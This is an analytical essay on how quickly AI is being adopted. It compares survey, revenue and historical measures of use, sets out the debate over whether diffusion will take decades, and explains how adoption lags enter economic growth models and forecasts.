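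Most of these firms use AI lightly. Only 10% of the British users described their use as extensive, and the average user had 1.6 kinds of AI technology in June 2026, up from 1.4 in 2023. In the United States, 57% of the firms that use AI apply it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a special supplement to the Census survey.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly ask a national sample of American workers aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI for their job. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that the share rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* shows that it had fallen to 40.5% three months later, in August 2026. Each survey has about 4,500 respondents, so chance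 alone would rarely produce a drop that large. The next survey should show whether use fell over the summer or a different mix of people answered.

The share of work hours in which people use AI is more useful to forecasters than the number of users, because a worker who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers used generative AI in 4.1% of all work hours in 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, while the time they saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of hours. Both shares were lower in August 2026, at 5.3% and 2.1%.

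Workers' own estimates of the time they spend using AI and the time it saves them imply that an hour with AI did the work of about 1.4 hours without it in 2024, and still did in August 2026. Models improved enormously in between, yet by these estimates the whole gain came from workers using AI more, with no increase in the time saved per hour of use. People are poor judges of the time they save, and they may have moved on to harder tasks. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models quickly lead to more output for the typical user.

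The summer drop also shows how much one new data point can change an extrapolation. From 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the share of work hours in which people use AI grew by about 28% a year. At that rate it would reach half by late 2034. With the August figure as the endpoint instead, growth is about 14% a year and the share would not reach half until 2044.

### Why the measures disagree

In late 2025, published estimates of AI adoption in the US ranged from 18% to 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three of the surveys behind them. The table adds the Census figure weighted by employment, from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

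| Measure, late 2025 | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18 |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its staff | 32 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41 |
| Workforce at firms whose executives report using language models | 54 |
| Workforce at firms whose executives report using any AI | 78 |

Allen attributes much of the gap between adoption estimates to firm size. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%. A count of firms therefore mostly reflects small businesses. However, weighting by employment closes less than a quarter of the gap, raising the Census figure from 18% to 32%, compared with the executives' 78%.

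The rest probably comes from how the questions are worded and who answers them. The Census Bureau originally designed its question to capture substantial use, and about a tenth of its respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives may know more, or may overreport because they feel they ought to be using AI. The workers' figure suggests that the Census survey undercounts AI use. If 41% of workers use AI but only 32% work at firms that report using it, some of the difference is government employees, whom the survey does not cover, but much of it must be workers whose employers don't know about their AI use or don't count it.

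Estimates of AI use among workers also depend on the sampling method. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a study involving the polling firm Gallup, which found that 28% of American employees use AI at least weekly, while Bick and colleagues' online survey gave 39.2% for the second quarter. The highest figures come from the least representative groups. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses in the payment data of the company Ramp paid for an AI product in September. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use, but 36% of them worked at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

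The averages also hide that AI use is widespread across occupations but rarely the norm for a particular task. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have at least half of the people who do them using AI.

### What AI companies earn

Revenue has grown much faster than any of these shares. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026). Its run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026). The share of workers using AI grew 29% in a year, before the summer drop.

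The two can both be right if a small number of customers buy a great deal. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, about 135,000 people, equivalent to less than 0.1% of American workers, would account for all of Anthropic's $81 billion. Hours of use also exclude the work agents do on their own. A programmer who spends five minutes instructing an agent that then works for six hours has used AI for five minutes, but the supplier bills for six hours of computing.

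Revenue measures how much computing customers buy better than it measures how much of their work has changed. It excludes free use and includes purchases that start-ups make with investors' money. But of these measures, it is the least likely to be inflated by careless survey answers, and it shows that at least some customers use AI for much more than occasional questions.

### Personal computers and the internet at the same age

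In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, 39.4% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* compares this with personal computers, which 20% used three years after their mass introduction. Internet use was about as low a similar time after its introduction.

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found in late 2024 that generative AI had spread through workplaces only about as fast as personal computers had. By August 2026, according to the Harvard tracker, generative AI had reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that computers took. For both findings to hold, computer use at work must have grown slowly after its first few years, whereas AI use kept climbing until the summer of 2026.

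Comparing the technologies at the same age favors AI, however. A personal computer cost thousands of dollars, and an employer had to buy one for each desk. ChatGPT was free and ran on machines people already owned, so AI spread quickly partly because of the decades already spent buying computers and connecting them. A firm that bought a clerk a computer in 1985 also expected the clerk to use it for much of the day, and few employers yet expect workers to use AI that much. The comparison shows that access is no longer the slow part, but it is little help in estimating how long firms will take to reorganize their work around AI.

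### Whether diffusion takes decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known case for slow diffusion, would expect this combination of fast uptake and shallow use. They hold that people, organizations and institutions can change only so fast, whatever the technology, and that change is slowest where errors are costly. Their main evidence comes from software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will return for trial. They and their colleagues found that almost all of about 50 such systems relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, although better ones had been available for years. Simple formulas are easier to test and to explain to a court, and nobody can foresee every condition in which a complex model will have to work.

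Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people's jobs to change, which will take time. As AI does more of a task, they think a growing share of work will consist of specifying what it should do, watching it and stepping in. A company that removed people before it had learned to supervise AI would run into expensive failures, so on this view a profit-seeking firm would choose to be cautious even without regulation.

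Their more recent work deals with two parts of this argument. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), written with Stephan Rabanser and others, they tested 14 models and found that reliability had improved much less than capability. They checked whether agents get the same result when they repeat a task, cope with small changes in the instructions, and can tell when they are likely to be wrong, as well as how serious their mistakes are. Newer models are much better than those tested, so the measured gap is probably out of date, but the distinction still matters because a firm can't hand over a process to an agent that succeeds on average but fails unpredictably. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, written with Justin Curl, they argue that cheap drafting may simply give both sides of a lawsuit more documents to answer, while the number of judges stays the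 same.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied to the original essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), pointing out that doctors and lawyers had adopted chatbots quickly, often without approval, in the fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expected the most caution. The wider criticism is that AI differs from the technologies on which the slow forecasts are based because it needs no new factory, anyone can copy a trained model at once, and the model can help connect itself to a firm's systems.

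Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025) that an AI that really matched a skilled employee would be easier to take on than a person. It could read the firm's records within minutes, and a firm that found a good one could copy it instead of risking another hire. Employers are also used to putting strangers to work, since they hire about five million people a month in the United States. Patel concluded that slow adoption was a sign that models still lacked important abilities, and that people who attributed it to the time technology takes to spread were making excuses for the models.

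This is the most serious challenge to the decades-long forecast, because it undermines the inference from past lags. But employers know how to judge a reference, who is liable for an employee's mistakes and how to dismiss someone, and they have no such routines for AI, which weakens the challenge. Evidence that AI will help with its own integration is mixed so far. In the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output a lot in new projects but hardly at all in old ones, where tangled systems make help most valuable.

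Adoption may also stay slow and then jump as many firms' lags end at once. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that firms would gain little from early models because connecting them took so much tedious work, and that before firms had finished, suppliers would be selling an agent that could join a company like a remote employee. Firms would then skip the intermediate stage.

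### Laboratories as their own first customers

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hospitals and courts will adopt AI slowly, AI itself might still improve quickly. An AI lab can use a new model in its own research before releasing it. The lab needs no license to do so, knows its own code and has staff who want the tool to work.

In OpenAI's November 2026 figures, its agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. So even at a leading AI company, some work moves to AI much sooner than other work. The figures cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which were probably the ones that looked suitable for AI.

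AI labs' internal use of their own models weakens the link that Narayanan and Kapoor draw between deployment and progress. They think AI must learn from real use, as self-driving cars did, so slow diffusion would slow invention too. But AI research happens in the lab, so models can be used for real work there and the feedback arrives the same day. This doesn't apply to medicine or law, where models need to learn things that can't be learned in the lab.

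Progress still depends on customers for money. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, which is a third more than its current run-rate revenue and excludes staff pay. The company doesn't need mass adoption, but it does need either much larger sales or investors who expect them. If customers stopped buying, research would slow within a year or two, however capable the agents were.

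### Brakes in growth models

Economic models of advanced AI have to turn all these frictions into a few numbers, and the results depend heavily on which ones they include. In GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues published through Epoch AI in 2025, spending on computing makes AI able to do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, some of which pays for more computing. Brakes enter as costs. One is an adjustment cost, which makes fast investment more expensive than slow investment, because builders, suppliers and managers can handle only so much at once. A common way to write the cost of adding I units to an existing stock K is

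cost = I + (φ / 2) × I² / K

The first term is the purchase price, and the second is the extra cost of haste. If an installed unit is worth q times its price, the most profitable rate of growth is

I / K = (q − 1) / φ

The result then depends entirely on φ. Suppose an installed unit is always worth three times its price and nothing wears out.

| φ | Growth of the stock per year (%) | Years to grow tenfold |
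|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 40 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 24.2 |

Economists can estimate φ for ordinary factories from past investment, but nobody has good evidence on its value for data centers and the firms that use them in a boom. Raising φ from 2 to 20 changes the forecast from an economic revolution within a few years to one that takes a generation. In GATE's simplest version, optimal investment is far higher than what companies are spending. That version may understate the obstacles to investment, or investors may be much less certain of the payoff than it assumes.

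GATE can also include frictions in moving workers between tasks. These matter most when tasks can't replace each other, because the gain from automation then depends on how quickly displaced workers retrain for the remaining tasks. For example, suppose output is limited by whichever task gets the least work, and AI takes over half of all tasks at no cost. If every displaced worker moves, the remaining tasks get twice as many people and output doubles. If only half of them move, output rises by 50%, and if none do, it doesn't rise at all.

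Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, includes a modest adoption lag in its definition of takeoff. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that can readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that can readily do all of them, and his median estimate is about three years. "Readily" means that a firm could profitably switch a task to AI with less than a year of work on its systems and procedures. The model has no separate lag for firms that take longer.

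Adding such a lag by hand shows that how it changes over time matters more than how long it is. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks in year 0 and all of them in year 3.

| Lag between ability and use | Year firms use AI for 20% of tasks | Year they use it for all | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Five years for every task | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Falls from five years to two | 5 | 5 | 0 |
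| Grows from one year to ten | 1 | 13 | 12 |

A constant lag delays the change but doesn't make it more gradual. If the lag shrinks because AI helps with its own integration, firms could switch everything at about the same time, as Aschenbrenner expected. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the last row, where firms automate easy tasks first, leaving legally protected tasks where errors are dangerous. Workers and governments have twelve years to adapt in the last row and none in the third, though AI's abilities arrive at the same pace in both.

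The lags in the table need not slow AI's improvement if they affect only ordinary firms. A lag in AI labs or chip production would lengthen the three years themselves.

### Forecasts and their record

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The institute published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

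Forecasters of this kind have recently underestimated the pace of AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did so by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

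That record should lower confidence in the dates around 2050, and perhaps in any forecast from people who were surprised several times in the same direction. It doesn't show that the company leaders will be right about the next ten years. Forecasts of test scores or revenue can be checked within 18 months, but nobody can yet check the claim that firms will take decades to reorganize. Long forecasts also have to account for obstacles that arise only after the period short forecasts cover.

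Forecasts of AI adoption have been more accurate than forecasts of AI capabilities, at least over short periods. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. Allen notes that about 9% expected to at the start of 2025, and that actual use was in line with this by the end of June. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. In early October, 24.6% were using it. Firms' expectations were close or slightly low during the same months in which forecasters badly underestimated what models could do. Six months is a short horizon and firms know their own plans, but the contrast suggests that better models did not lead many firms to adopt AI earlier than planned.

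Earlier in 2026, Patel had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid advance in mathematics. Mathematics may be a poor guide to other work, because computers can check proofs and companies don't have to reorganize to use them. But AI research is closer to mathematics than most jobs are, because many of its results can be scored.

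Erdil gave a slower forecast in a debate that Patel hosted later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. This forecast follows from Erdil's long-standing view that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the whole economy, which needs vast amounts of computing and other capital, and that AI research done by AI can't get far ahead of this broader automation.

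### Disagreement about capability and disagreement about lag

These forecasts are about different things. The institute's panel and Patel were forecasting what AI will be able to do, and their dates are about twenty years apart. Erdil was forecasting full automation, which requires that ability and also the machines, power and investment to use it everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly forecasting the lag between AI gaining an ability and its widespread use. They could accept much of what Patel says about 2030 and still expect most offices to look familiar that year, although they also doubt that tests measure ability at a real job.

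Two forecasters can predict the same date for different reasons. Suppose one expects AI to be able to do half of all office work by 2028 and firms to take 17 years to hand that work over, while the other expects AI to reach that ability in 2042 and firms to take three years. Both predict that AI will be doing half of office work in 2045, but they disagree about the 2030s. The first expects very capable systems that most firms barely use, so a new competitor that used them fully could take over an industry. The second expects a useful assistant that still fails at many jobs, so no competitor could do much better than the existing firms.

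The time firms take to adopt AI for tasks it already does well enough would distinguish them. The share of working hours that involve AI doesn't show this because it mixes tasks that AI does well with tasks that it can't do. In tests on Epoch AI's own work, no model met the standard for an employee, so part of the shallow use is due to a lack of ability, as Patel argued. Data on single tasks are more informative. Freelance translation lost about 30% of its demand within months of ChatGPT's release, because customers could replace the whole service without changing anything else. Code written by AI took longer to reach finished products, and doctors may want years of results before they trust a better sepsis tool than the one that failed in hospitals.

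The lag between AI becoming good enough at a task and people handing the task over to it probably varies too much to forecast as a single number for the whole economy. It seems to be a few months where a buyer can judge the result and switch suppliers, a year or more where a team has to change how it works, and unknown where a person must answer for errors. The biggest limit on the forecasts is that nobody publishes, for each task, when AI became good enough and when half the people doing the task had stopped doing it themselves.
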